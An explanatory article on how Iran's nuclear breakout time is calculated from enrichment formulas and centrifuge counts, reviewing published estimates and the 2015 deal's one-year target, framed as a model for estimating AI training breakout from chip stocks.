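# Nuclear breakout estimates for Iran as a model for estimating AI training time from chip stocks

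## What breakout time means and how it is calculated

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. Weapon-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, compared with less than 1% in natural uranium. Breakout time excludes the later steps, called weaponization, which range from making metal parts to fitting a warhead on a missile. Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, reports estimates of a few months to two years for these steps.

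*The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson, Arms Control Association, 2020) notes that every country has a breakout time. The term is widely used because of Iran. In 2015 Iran and six other states agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited Iran's enrichment machines and its stock of enriched uranium. The Obama administration wanted those limits to keep Iran about a year from having enough material for a bomb, and members of Congress judged the deal largely by that number. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* attributes part of the measure's appeal to its being quantitative, which lets people compare one set of limits with another.

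Breakout time gives protection only if it is at least as long as other governments need to detect a violation and respond. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen, 2015) treats it as the sum of these two periods. Olli Heinonen, who used to run inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects declared nuclear sites, expected inspectors to notice an open breakout attempt within about two weeks. If Iran tried to hide its activity, collecting and re-checking environmental samples could take three months before anyone acted.

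People who propose limits on AI training have begun to ask a similar question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of computer arithmetic) and tracking AI chips to check compliance. The chips would still exist under such a ban, so member countries would want to know how fast a country that broke it could train a forbidden model. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) argues that a pause in AI development holds only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, explicitly follows the Iran deal and proposes a margin of at least two to three years. The basic calculation for both nuclear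 and AI breakout divides the amount of work required by the rate at which a stock of machines can do it.

### Enrichment

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 and 99.3% uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by only about 1%. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas very fast, so that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall and the gas nearer the center becomes slightly richer in uranium-235.

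Enrichment splits the uranium that goes in, called the feed, into enriched uranium, called the product, and depleted uranium, called the tails. The tails usually still contain 0.3% to 0.4% uranium-235, because extracting the rest would take a lot of work and yield little.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology* explains that plants join centrifuges into cascades because no centrifuge can enrich enough material in a single step, even for reactor fuel. Each stage of a cascade passes its enriched gas to the next. Iran's advanced machines ran in cascades of 174 before the strikes of June 2025. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium, depending on how the plant connects them. An inspector who counts the machines therefore learns what a plant could do but not much about what its owner intends.

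The IAEA classifies uranium as low enriched below 20% uranium-235 and as highly enriched at 20% or above. Iran's stocks have mostly been enriched to three levels, up to 5%, near 20% and up to 60%, and these are the main starting points for breakout estimates.

### The formulas

Call the masses of feed, product and tails $F$, $P$ and $W$ (for waste), all in kilograms of uranium. Call the fraction of uranium-235 in each of them $x_f$, $x_p$ and $x_w$. No uranium disappears in a centrifuge, so the masses must balance, both for uranium as a whole and for uranium-235:

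$$F = P + W, \qquad F x_f = P x_p + W x_w$$

Substituting one into the other gives the feed that a given amount of product requires:

$$F = P\,\frac{x_p - x_w}{x_f - x_w}$$

This settles how much uranium has to pass through the plant, but it contains no information about effort. For that, engineers use the separative work unit (SWU), which rests on a "value function" $V(x)$ of the uranium-235 fraction $x$:

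$$V(x) = (2x - 1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_p) + W\,V(x_w) - F\,V(x_f)$$

Here $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. $V$ gives each kilogram of uranium a value based on how far it is from an even mixture of the two isotopes. It is zero at $x = 0.5$ and rises toward both ends, very steeply as $x$ approaches 0 or 1. Separative work is the total value of the output minus the value of the input. Because $V$ is a pure number, separative work is measured in kilograms, and a centrifuge's rating is the number of SWU it can deliver in a year.

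The shape of $V$ looks arbitrary, and in *SWU for U and Me* the physicist Bernstein (2009) set out to find where it came from after seeing the unit in news reports about Iran. Paul Dirac introduced $V$ in an unpublished 1941 paper, and Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls derived it again the following year. They began with entropy, a measure of how mixed a sample is. A small separation step that makes half of a sample richer by an amount $d$ and the other half poorer by $d$ changes the entropy in proportion to $d^2/(x(1-x))$. Fuchs and Peierls divided this by $x(1-x)$, which is proportional to the share of molecule pairs with two different isotopes, because they considered work done on identical pairs wasted. $V$ is then the function whose second derivative is $1/(x(1-x))^2$. Bernstein writes that he cannot make sense of the division, since a centrifuge acts on single molecules, not pairs. He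 preferred a later argument from free energy that gives the same function.

He also complains that most accounts drop the two constants of integration without saying why. Adding $ax + b$ to the value function changes the separative work by $a(Px_p + Wx_w - Fx_f) + b(P + W - F)$. Both brackets are zero because uranium is conserved, so the constants do not affect an estimate.

The last step is a division. With $N$ machines that each deliver $s$ SWU a year,

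$$\text{time in days} = 365 \times \frac{\text{SWU needed}}{N \times s}$$

### A worked example

Suppose a state wants 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. It starts from natural uranium at 0.711%, leaves tails of 0.3%, and has 9,000 centrifuges that each deliver 1 SWU a year. This is roughly the position Heinonen described for Iran in March 2015, using the upper end of his performance range for the IR-1, Iran's first-generation centrifuge.

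The feed comes first:

$$F = 25 \times \frac{0.900 - 0.003}{0.00711 - 0.003} = 5{,}456 \text{ kg}$$

Of that, 25 kg ends up as product and 5,431 kg as tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. So

$$\text{SWU} = 25 \times 1.758 + 5{,}431 \times 5.771 - 5{,}456 \times 4.869 \approx 4{,}823$$

(Recalculating from the rounded figures shown here may change the last digits.) The plant delivers 9,000 SWU a year, so the enrichment takes 0.536 of a year, or about 196 days. Heinonen estimated about 5,000 SWU and six to seven months for a slightly larger target of 27 kg.

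The product contributes only 44 to that sum. Nearly all of the 4,823 is the difference between about 31,300 for the tails and 26,600 for the feed. Most of the effort in making a small amount of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium therefore goes into sorting through several tonnes of material that end up as waste. This is also why the assumption about the tails noticeably changes the result.

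Now keep everything the same and change only the starting material.

| Feed | Uranium needed (kg) | Work (SWU) | Days with 9,000 machines at 1 SWU a year | Share of the work from natural uranium already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 5,456 | 4,823 | 196 | 0% |
| 5% | 477 | 1,389 | 56 | 71% |
| 20% | 114 | 462 | 19 | 90% |
| 60% | 38 | 113 | 5 | 98% |

A state that holds enough 5% uranium has already done about 71% of the work of enriching it to 90%. Making the 477 kg of 5% uranium takes 3,434 SWU, and taking it to 90% takes another 1,389, for the original total of 4,823. The shares are exact as long as the tails stay at 0.3%. For 20% uranium, Davenport and Masterson put the share at about 90%, which matches the table.

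The percentages are misleading because they measure the share of uranium-235, while the work of enrichment is removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment there are 19, at 20% there are 4, and at 90% there is one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. Enriching to 5% therefore removes about 120 of the 140 unwanted atoms, leaving only 19 for the later stages to work on. The mass column shows the same pattern, since a plant must handle more than five tonnes if it starts from natural uranium but less than half a tonne if it starts from 5% uranium.

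Many power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, and reaching that level takes most of the separative work needed to make uranium for a weapon. Limits on a country's stock of this uranium in gas form can therefore matter as much as limits on its centrifuges.

The physicist Richard Garwin independently built a spreadsheet for the same calculation, and Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute published some of its results in 2021. In his spreadsheet, with tails of 0.4%, one kilogram of 90% uranium takes 170.42 SWU from natural uranium, 63.29 from 3.67% uranium (the highest level the 2015 deal allowed) and 17.70 from 19.75% uranium. The formulas above reproduce all three figures to the second decimal.

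### Twenty-five kilograms of what?

The worked example used a round target of 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which is slightly below the official one. The IAEA's benchmark for one weapon is the "significant quantity", which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235. At 90% enrichment, that amount requires 27.8 kg of uranium. The 25 kg in the example contains only 22.5 kg of uranium-235, 10% less than a significant quantity.

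Sources often confuse the mass of uranium-235 with the mass of the enriched uranium that contains it. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, but Davenport and Masterson give it as "25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium". Heinonen gives it as about 27 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which contains roughly 25 kg of uranium-235. Henderson explicitly converts one mass to the other, calculating that a plant with 6,000 SWU a year and 19.75% feed could produce 338 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, which contains about 305 kg of uranium-235, or 12 significant quantities.

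In the worked example, the correct figure raises the work from 4,823 to 5,359 SWU and the time from 196 to 217 days. This three-week error is modest, but the same misreading causes a larger error with less enriched material. A significant quantity weighs about 42 kg at 60% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%, so 25 kg of 20% enriched uranium would contain only a fifth of a significant quantity.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which one can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. It is not a recipe or a physical minimum. The figure includes unavoidable processing losses, and the agency warns against mistaking it for a critical mass. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the figure determines how often inspectors must visit to prevent anyone from diverting one significant quantity between visits.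 The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would need about twice as many inspections, and its budget is already tight, so proposals to change the number quickly become political. Breakout analysts have borrowed this inspection-planning unit, and it works well enough as a common target if everyone uses the same version.

A separate objection is that one weapon's worth is the wrong amount to measure. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argues that Iran could not trust a warhead it had never tested, and that if it tested its only bomb, it would reveal its intentions and have nothing left to deter anyone with. Davenport and Masterson also think it highly improbable that Iran would break out for a single device. Iran Watch calculates times for five weapons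 for a similar reason, five being the goal of Iran's program before 2004. The objection seems right about how a government would behave. It matters less when breakout time is used as a warning, since an outside power would presumably want to step in before Iran has enough material for its first bomb.

Analysts also choose which enrichment level counts as breakout. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, argued that the breakout time was zero because Iran already had enough 60% uranium to be sure of making an explosive from it. They also said that enriching that stock to 90% would have taken a few more weeks. The two figures differ because they use different target enrichment levels, not because they reflect different views of Iran's centrifuges.

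### What an analyst has to choose

Breakout estimates differ because people put different numbers into the same undisputed formulas. These inputs are the kilograms of uranium per weapon, the SWU per centrifuge, the number of centrifuges actually running, the size and enrichment of the stock, the enrichment of the tails, and the allowance for set-up time and losses.

Breakout time is proportional to the amount of uranium assumed per weapon. Iran Watch assumes 20 kg of 90% uranium, counted while it is still in gas form, which cuts the worked example from 196 days to 156. Davenport and Masterson instead expect that a country that has never built a weapon would need the full significant quantity or more, because it would waste some material in manufacturing.

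The output of each machine is harder for outsiders to determine. Heinonen put the IR-1 at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, and Iran Watch uses 0.8, based on production records from before 2016. At 0.75 SWU, the 196-day estimate becomes 261 days. Heinonen and Henderson warned in *How to Make Sure Iran's One Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does not Shrink* that nobody outside knew the IR-1's exact output, so American estimates might understate Iran's capacity. Davenport and Masterson were less worried about the IR-1 because they had more than a decade of IAEA reports on it. They also cite a *New York Times* report that the United States ran its own IR-1s to test its assumptions. They saw more uncertainty in the advanced models, which have a much shorter public record. Published ratings for the IR-2m support this view: Henderson gives 3 to 5 SWU a year, Iran Watch 4 and Heinonen 5. A thousand of these machines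 could therefore add 3,000 to 5,000 SWU a year to a plant.

Analysts must decide how many centrifuges to count, which is partly a judgment about the future. In March 2015 Iran had about 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges in operation and nearly as many more installed but idle. Counting all 18,000 halves the breakout time to 98 days, but that estimate holds only if Iran could start the idle ones promptly and keep them running.

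Breakout time depends on both the enrichment and the size of the enriched uranium stock. The table above assumes that the state has enough of each kind of feed. If it has only 240 kg of 5% uranium, about half of what it needs, then roughly half of the product has to come from natural uranium, and the time is about 126 days instead of 56. Published stock figures are easy to misread in two ways. Some give the weight of uranium and others the weight of uranium hexafluoride, which is about two-thirds uranium. The 2015 deal's limit of 300 kg of hexafluoride, for example, amounted to about 203 kg of uranium. The IAEA also reports enrichment as "up to" a level, so the average is lower. Iran Watch allows for this by treating "up to 60%" as 54%, which raises the work for 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from 113 to 140 SWU, almost a quarter more.

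Richer tails reduce the enrichment work but require more feed. If the state in the worked example accepts tails of 0.4% instead of 0.3%, it needs 4,261 SWU and 173 days, but uses 7,203 kg of natural uranium instead of 5,456 kg. A government in a hurry with plenty of feed would probably accept the richer tails. Henderson mentions breakout scenarios in which the tails are as rich as 2% and the plant feeds them back in later.

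Set-up time and losses are the least certain inputs. Iran may need to rearrange cascades set up for reactor fuel before they can produce weapon-grade uranium, some centrifuges will fail along the way, and uranium stored in another chemical form must be converted back to gas before it can be enriched. Henderson says his figures assume perfect performance, which he considers unlikely even without sabotage. The formula also assumes an ideal cascade that never mixes gas of different enrichment levels, and real cascades are somewhat less efficient.

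How much these choices matter depends heavily on what the state starts with. The next table changes one assumption at a time, and its two-week set-up period is only an illustration.

| Assumption changed | Days from natural uranium | Days from 60% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| None (25 kg of 90% uranium, 1 SWU per machine, 0.3% tails, no set-up time) | 196 | 4.6 |
| 27.8 kg of product | 217 | 5.1 |
| 20 kg of product | 156 | 3.7 |
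| 0.75 SWU per machine | 261 | 6.1 |
| 0.4% tails | 173 | 4.5 |
| Two weeks of set-up | 210 | 18.6 |

Small differences in assumptions add up when they all push the estimate in the same direction. For 9,000 machines starting from natural uranium, an analyst who assumes 20 kg, 1 SWU per machine and 0.4% tails gets 138 days, while one who assumes 27.8 kg, 0.75 SWU and 0.3% tails gets 290 days. Each of these inputs comes from a respectable source. For this reason, Crisis Group, which studies conflicts and how to prevent them, described breakout time as "estimated rather than calculated". Even the governments that negotiated with Iran got different breakout times from the same data, because they disagreed about average centrifuge output and about how long it takes to convert uranium into feed, rearrange cascades and recycle waste.

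Two weeks of preparation add little to the estimate for a state that starts from natural uranium, but they make it four times as long for a state with enough 60% uranium. In the second case, the SWU calculation, which is the most precise part of the method, accounts for less than five of the nineteen days. The rest depends on how quickly engineers could get the cascades ready, for which no public formula exists. Iran Watch leaves out the time to build a plant and install the machines, so it presents its results as theoretical minimums.

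## Iran before the 2015 deal: estimates from one month to seven

Between 2013 and 2015 Iran had about 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges, but only about half of them were enriching uranium. *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2015), a study for the Wisconsin Project, lists 9,156 running and 6,264 idle in the main plant at Natanz for most of 2015. Most of the other IR-1s were at Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain. Natanz also had about 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m centrifuges, which Iran had installed but never fed with uranium.

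In the autumn of 2013 Iran had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to near 20%, as well as a larger stock enriched to 3.5%. Under an interim deal reached that November, it diluted part of the 20% stock and turned the rest into oxide, which centrifuges cannot enrich. By March 2015 it had 7.5 to 8 tonnes of the 3.5% gas.

The shortest estimate came from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group headed by David Albright. In October 2013 it estimated that breakout would take 1.0 to 1.6 months if Iran used all its near-20% enriched uranium, as IBTimes UK reported in *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*. The US government estimated two to three months. Secretary of State John Kerry told a Senate committee "about two months", according to Albright and Stricker in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*.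 Kerry did not give the assumptions behind his estimate, which Heinonen thought were important to know. Albright and Burkhard (2020) later recalculated the pre-deal breakout time without any near-20% feed in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* and got 2.2 months.

| Estimate | Feed | IR-1s counted | SWU a year per machine | Uranium per weapon | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
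| Albright's institute, October 2013 | Enriched stocks, including all near-20% | Installed machines | Simulated | 25 kg | 1.0–1.6 months |
| US government, 2014–2015 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 2–3 months |
| Heinonen, March 2015 | Natural | 9,000 | 1 | 27 kg | 6–7 months |
| Same | 3.5% | 9,000 | 1 | 27 kg | 3 months |
| Same | Natural | 18,000 | 1 | 27 kg | About 3 months |
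| Same | 3.5% | 18,000 | 1 | 27 kg | 4–6 weeks |
| Lincy and Milhollin, November 2015 | Natural | 9,000 | 0.79 | 16 kg after losses | 6.8 months |
| Same | 3.5% | 9,000 | 0.79 | 16 kg after losses | 1.6 months |
| Albright and Burkhard, 2020, for the period before the deal | 3.5% | Over 18,000 | Adjusted from simulations | 25 kg | 2.2 months |

### Reconciling the estimates

Heinonen's four results alone range from four weeks to seven months, so most of the spread cannot come from disagreement about how good Iran's centrifuges were. The next table starts from his longest case and applies the formulas from the previous section, with tails of 0.3%. Each row changes one more assumption and keeps the earlier changes.

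| Assumption changed | Work (SWU) | Months at 1 SWU per machine | Months at 0.75 SWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural uranium, 9,000 machines, 27 kg) | 5,209 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| 3.5% feed | 1,925 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 18,000 machines | 1,925 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 25 kg per weapon | 1,782 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 20% feed | 462 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Switching to 3.5% feed divides the time by 2.7, and counting the idle machines then halves it. Lowering the target by two kilograms cuts it by about 7%. On a logarithmic scale, the feed accounts for 56% of the fall from 6.9 months to 1.2, the idle machines for 39%, and the lower target for 4%. Assuming 0.75 SWU instead of 1 lengthens every estimate by a third, which is too little to explain the gap between one month and seven.

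The natural-uranium figure was unrealistic for Iran in March 2015, because Iran had enough 3.5% gas for about seven bombs by Lincy and Milhollin's count and no reason to leave it unused. But the figure was useful to the negotiators, who wanted to remove most of that stock and needed to know how long Iran would take without it. Heinonen considered adding the IR-2ms as well as the idle IR-1s, and wrote that the IR-2ms would cut the times by a third. With his own ratings (5 SWU for an IR-2m and 1 for an IR-1), the formula gives a cut of 22%.

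Some of the agreement in the first table is accidental. Heinonen and the Wisconsin Project's Lincy and Milhollin both got nearly seven months from natural uranium because two differences in their assumptions almost exactly cancelled out. Heinonen divided 5,000 SWU by 9,000 a year, while Lincy and Milhollin assumed a smaller bomb and weaker centrifuges and divided 4,000 by 7,110.

With 3.5% feed, the two estimates diverge, to three months and 1.6 months. Lincy and Milhollin, who gave the shorter estimate, assumed tails of 1%, which is richer than natural uranium. The formulas reproduce their figure of 955 SWU for 20 kg of product (16 kg plus an allowance for losses). With tails of 0.3%, they would have needed 1,426 SWU, and their estimate would have been 2.4 months.

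The US estimate of two to three months is also consistent with more than one set of assumptions, so we can't tell from the estimate alone which ones US officials used. With uranium enriched to 3.5% as feed, 18,000 centrifuges need 1.3 to 1.8 months to produce a full significant quantity, and a few weeks of set-up bring the total to about two months. With the same feed and no set-up time, 9,000 centrifuges need 2.6 to 3.5 months.

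The last row of the reconstruction is well below every estimate in the published list. About 200 kg of near-20% gas contains some 135 kg of uranium, more than the 114 kg that the ideal formula requires, so by that formula 18,000 machines would finish in 9 to 13 days. The shortest published estimate, 1.0 to 1.6 months, came from Albright's institute, whose analysts worked with engineers at the University of Virginia to simulate how Iran's actual cascades would perform. It is longer than the formula's result because it assumes that the cascades perform worse than ideal ones. Albright and Burkhard warn that ideal-cascade calculations seriously understate the time for a program like Iran's.

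The 2013 estimate of one month and the 2014 estimate of two differ partly because Iran's stockpile had changed. After the interim deal removed the uranium gas enriched to nearly 20%, the institute's own estimate rose to between 1.9 and 2.2 months.

An Iranian website published an apparently semi-official study with a much longer estimate of 18 months or more. The study assumed that Iran would start from natural uranium, use only the 9,000 centrifuges that were running, and need at least six months to rearrange cascades. It also raised the work required from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU to allow for inefficiencies, although its figure for output per centrifuge already included them. Albright and Stricker revised these assumptions one at a time. Removing the double counting gave 6.7 to 10.5 months, starting from 3.5% enriched uranium reduced that to 2.2 to 3.5 months, and counting every installed IR-1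 reduced it to 1.1 to 1.8 months. They then added some weeks for rearranging cascades, which brought their estimate to two to three months.

### Measuring the output of an IR-1

By 2015 these analysts differed by only about a third over the output of an IR-1, down from a more than fourfold gap in 2009. Joshua Pollack collected 33 published estimates in Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010). The earliest, from March 2003, was 7 to 15 SWU a year. Most of those from the next few years were between 1 and 3, and by the end of 2009 several were below 1. Many of the older numbers came from unnamed officials or from the European machines thought to be the IR-1's ancestors. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow*, Ivan Oelrich called their basis hearsay at best and circular citation at worst.

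The IAEA does not collect centrifuge ratings, which it treats as proprietary, but an average can be calculated from what it does report: how much gas goes into the cascades, how much enriched gas comes out and how many machines are running. Between 18 November 2008 and 31 January 2009, Iran made 171 kg of gas at about 3.5%, containing roughly 116 kg of uranium. At tails of 0.4%, each kilogram of uranium takes 3.64 SWU, so the plant did about 420 SWU in 74 days, or 2,070 a year. Inspectors counted 3,772 machines in early November and 3,936 at the start of February, which gives an average of 0.53 to 0.55 SWU per machine a year. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) lists 0.52 to 0.55 for the same winter.

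Two weak points in the method came up in a dispute over Fordow, which Western governments exposed in September 2009. Iran planned to put 3,000 IR-1s there. Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka argued that the plant was too small to be of much use for weapons, because it would need about four years to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium. Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, estimated roughly one year. Nearly all of the difference came from the output they assumed per machine. Oelrich and Barzashka used 0.44 SWU, while Albright and Brannan thought 1.0 to 1.5 was reasonable for new cascades.

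Breakout estimates can depend heavily on whose records they use, especially over short periods. *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis* (Barzashka and Oelrich, 2009) uses the IAEA's calibrated measurements, while the critics had used the Iranian operators' logbooks. In the logbooks, output per centrifuge rose from 0.46 to 1.0 SWU between the early summer and autumn of 2009. In the calibrated data, it rose from 0.43 to 0.49 over roughly the same months. The logbooks sometimes erred low instead. The IAEA's figure for enriched gas in November 2008 was 209 kg higher than the roughly 630 kg in the operators' daily accounts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran's Uranium*.

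The other weak point is the machine count. Albright and Brannan believed that many of the centrifuges in the IAEA's total were broken or unused, so the working ones must have been better than the average suggested. Barzashka and Oelrich replied that this would justify the higher figures only if at least half of the centrifuges were idle. Jones (2011), in *Recalibrating Tehran's Nuclear Breakout Capability*, later pointed out that the argument hardly matters for Natanz itself, because 5,200 machines at 0.89 SWU a year and 5,750 at 0.80 both produce about 4,600 SWU a year. It does matter for predicting the output of a plant that is not yet running, as both sides did for Fordow, or for adding idle machines to the total.

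Oelrich compared the inspectors' data to the radar track of a missile test. Analysts can only guess at a missile's range from photographs and similar rockets until a test flight gives them a measurement, and averaging that measurement with the old guesses makes no sense. He was right, and Albright's institute soon moved much closer to his numbers, putting the average at 0.5 to 1.0 SWU by February 2010. In Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010), Pollack announced a truce in the "SWU Wars".

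The measurement of 2009 performance was good, but it predicted 2010 poorly. Oelrich and Barzashka had expected Fordow to perform as Natanz recently had. Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, said this was almost certainly too low because Iran was learning. According to Albright and Walrond, Natanz reached about 0.9 SWU per machine in early 2010, then fell back to 0.74 by August 2011. Barzashka herself found a 60% improvement during 2010, according to Eurasia Review's *Report Shows Iran Improved Uranium Enrichment In 2010* (2011). Even so, Lincy and Milhollin's average in 2015 was 0.79, below the 1.0 to 1.5 that Albright and Brannan had thought reasonable.

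### Disagreement over how Iran would use its cascades

How well a plant can make weapon-grade uranium depends on how its centrifuges are arranged as well as on its output in SWU. This was already a problem in early 2009, when the press and the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that Iran had enough material for a bomb. Iran had 683 kg of uranium at 3.5%, which a perfect cascade could turn into about 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. Kemp and Glaser (2009), in *Statement on Iran's ability to make a nuclear weapon*, objected that Iran's cascades were far from perfect for this purpose. If Iran used them as they were, they would waste so much uranium that it would need about three times more feed than it had. If Iran rearranged them, its existing stock would be enough, but the work would take several months and be visible.

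They estimate that the first route would take about three years at Iran's current output and the second roughly one. The longer route gives less warning because Iran would spend the first 31 months making reactor-grade uranium under inspection, as it already does. Other governments would have only about four months to react once it began enriching to weapon grade. The second route, rearranging the cascades, would give them about a year. A single breakout time counted from today doesn't show this difference in warning.

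Albright, Brannan and Shire (2009), in *Nuclear Weapon Breakout Scenarios*, answered that Iran could break out in under six months, but would more probably use a secret plant. Their objection to the machine count was fair, since Kemp and Glaser had left out nearly 2,000 installed centrifuges. Their output figure of 1.5 to 2 SWU looks too high in hindsight, because it was three to four times what the IAEA data implied for that winter.

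Two years later, Albright's institute was defending the longer estimate. Greg Jones, writing for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, calculated that Iran could make 20 kg in two months. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Debunking Gregory Jones Again*, maintained that it would take at least six, and Jones reported that the International Institute for Strategic Studies thought Iran was at least two years away. Jones considered the difference between two months and six decisive, because diplomacy could still work in six months, but inspectors might not detect a two-month breakout in time.

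Output per machine was a minor issue this time. At the 4,600 SWU a year that Jones used for Natanz, the ideal formula gives 2.5 to 3.7 months to produce 20 kg from 3.5% feed, depending on the tails assay, and Iran's small near-20% stock would shorten that. Albright and Walrond objected that the separative work calculator Jones used could not show how the existing cascades would behave. Jones replied that his critics had published no calculations, so their six-month estimate could not be checked.

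Jones relied on one earlier result, a 2008 paper in which Glaser found that Iran could complete the final enrichment without rearranging its cascades. *The Iranian Nuclear Program* (Zarif, 2012) records that in October 2011 Glaser said the paper had left out certain effects and that the most credible scenarios involved some rearrangement. By December, Jones was estimating in *Iran's Efforts to Develop Nuclear Weapons Explicated* (2011) that an all-out effort would take two to six months, a range that included both his own figure and his opponents'.

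In April 2012, Zarif, at the American Enterprise Institute, compared estimates from five groups. His own worst case, which he considered highly unlikely, was 16 days for a weapon using 15 kg of uranium and 37 days for one using 25 kg. The amount of uranium grew by two-thirds but the time more than doubled, because Iran's stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20% covered most of what the smaller amount required, while for the larger amount Iran would first have had to make much more of that feed. Breakout time is proportional to the uranium needed per weapon only while the state has enough of its most enriched feed.

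Zarif also checked his earlier forecasts against the IAEA's next report. His forecast for the stock of 3.5% enriched uranium was off by only 2.5%, but he had predicted that 6,720 centrifuges would be running at Natanz, and the inspectors found 8,808. He did not expect his centrifuge forecasts to improve, because the number depended on how many machines Iran was able and willing to bring into service.

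The rival estimates then converged as Iran's stocks grew. Albright's institute estimated two to four months or more in 2012, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Enrichment Pace*. In September 2013, Jones (2013), *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stocks Can Produce Enough HEU*, estimated six weeks, and a month later the institute published its estimate of 1.0 to 1.6 months. The additional near-20% uranium probably narrowed the gap more than the argument had, because it left much less enrichment to disagree about.

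## The 2015 nuclear deal and its twelve-month target

In the talks that led to the 2015 deal, American officials chose a breakout time first and then looked for limits that would produce it. Their instructions were to raise Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, an explainer by a former official of the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

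The year had to cover both detecting a violation and responding to it. Heinonen and Henderson expected that establishing almost any violation would take several months. The IAEA and American agencies would have to reach a technical judgment, and political leaders would have to accept it and then persuade other governments. A dispute over access to a suspicious site could take up to 24 days under the deal's procedure. The rest of the year was for diplomatic pressure, sanctions or military action. Before the deal, the US government estimated breakout time at two to three months, which would have left little or no time for such a response. However, the public record doesn't show anyone adding these steps up to exactly twelve months, and the figure looks more like a round number with some margin.

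### Working back from a year

For a breakout time of one year, the number of machines multiplied by their yearly output must equal the SWU needed for one weapon. That requirement depends on how much enriched uranium Iran already holds, so negotiators could allow more machines if Iran held less enriched uranium. The former official in Defense One describes the same trade-off. The table below applies the earlier formulas to a full significant quantity (27.8 kg at 90%), assuming 0.9 SWU per machine per year and tails of 0.3%. Its figures are not official.

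| 3.67% uranium gas Iran may keep | IR-1s that give a breakout time of one year |
|---|---|
| None | 6,000 |
| 300 kg | 4,900 |
| 600 kg | 3,900 |
| 1,100 kg or more | 2,100 |

For each extra 100 kg of gas, Iran has to give up about 350 machines. The deal allowed 5,060 machines and 300 kg, which is close to the second row. The US administration had originally demanded a limit of a few hundred machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top-secret U.S. replica of Iran nuclear sites key to weapons deal* (2015). Officials told the paper that they had accepted more machines but insisted in return on a cap on the stock and restrictions on how Iran arranged its cascades.

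*Annex I*, the nuclear annex published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the detailed limits. For ten years Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, in at most 30 cascades at Natanz. For fifteen years it could not enrich above 3.67%, hold more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, or keep any nuclear material at Fordow. Iran had to dilute the rest of its low-enriched hexafluoride or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. Its remaining near-20% uranium oxide had to be made into fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran, sent abroad, or diluted to 3.67% or less. The excess centrifuges went into storage under IAEA monitoring.

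To check that these limits give about a year, start with the stock. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium, and with tails of 0.3% it yields

$$P = 202.8 \times \frac{0.0367 - 0.003}{0.900 - 0.003} = 7.6 \text{ kg}$$

of weapon-grade uranium, for 526 SWU of work. If the target is 25 kg, the other 17.4 kg has to come from natural uranium, which takes another 3,353 SWU. The total is 3,879 SWU. At 0.9 SWU each, 5,060 machines deliver 4,554 SWU a year, so the job takes 0.85 of a year. A full significant quantity needs 4,419 SWU.

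| SWU a year per IR-1 | Months for 25 kg | Months for 27.8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.5 | 13.1 |
| 0.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| 1.0 | 9.2 | 10.5 |

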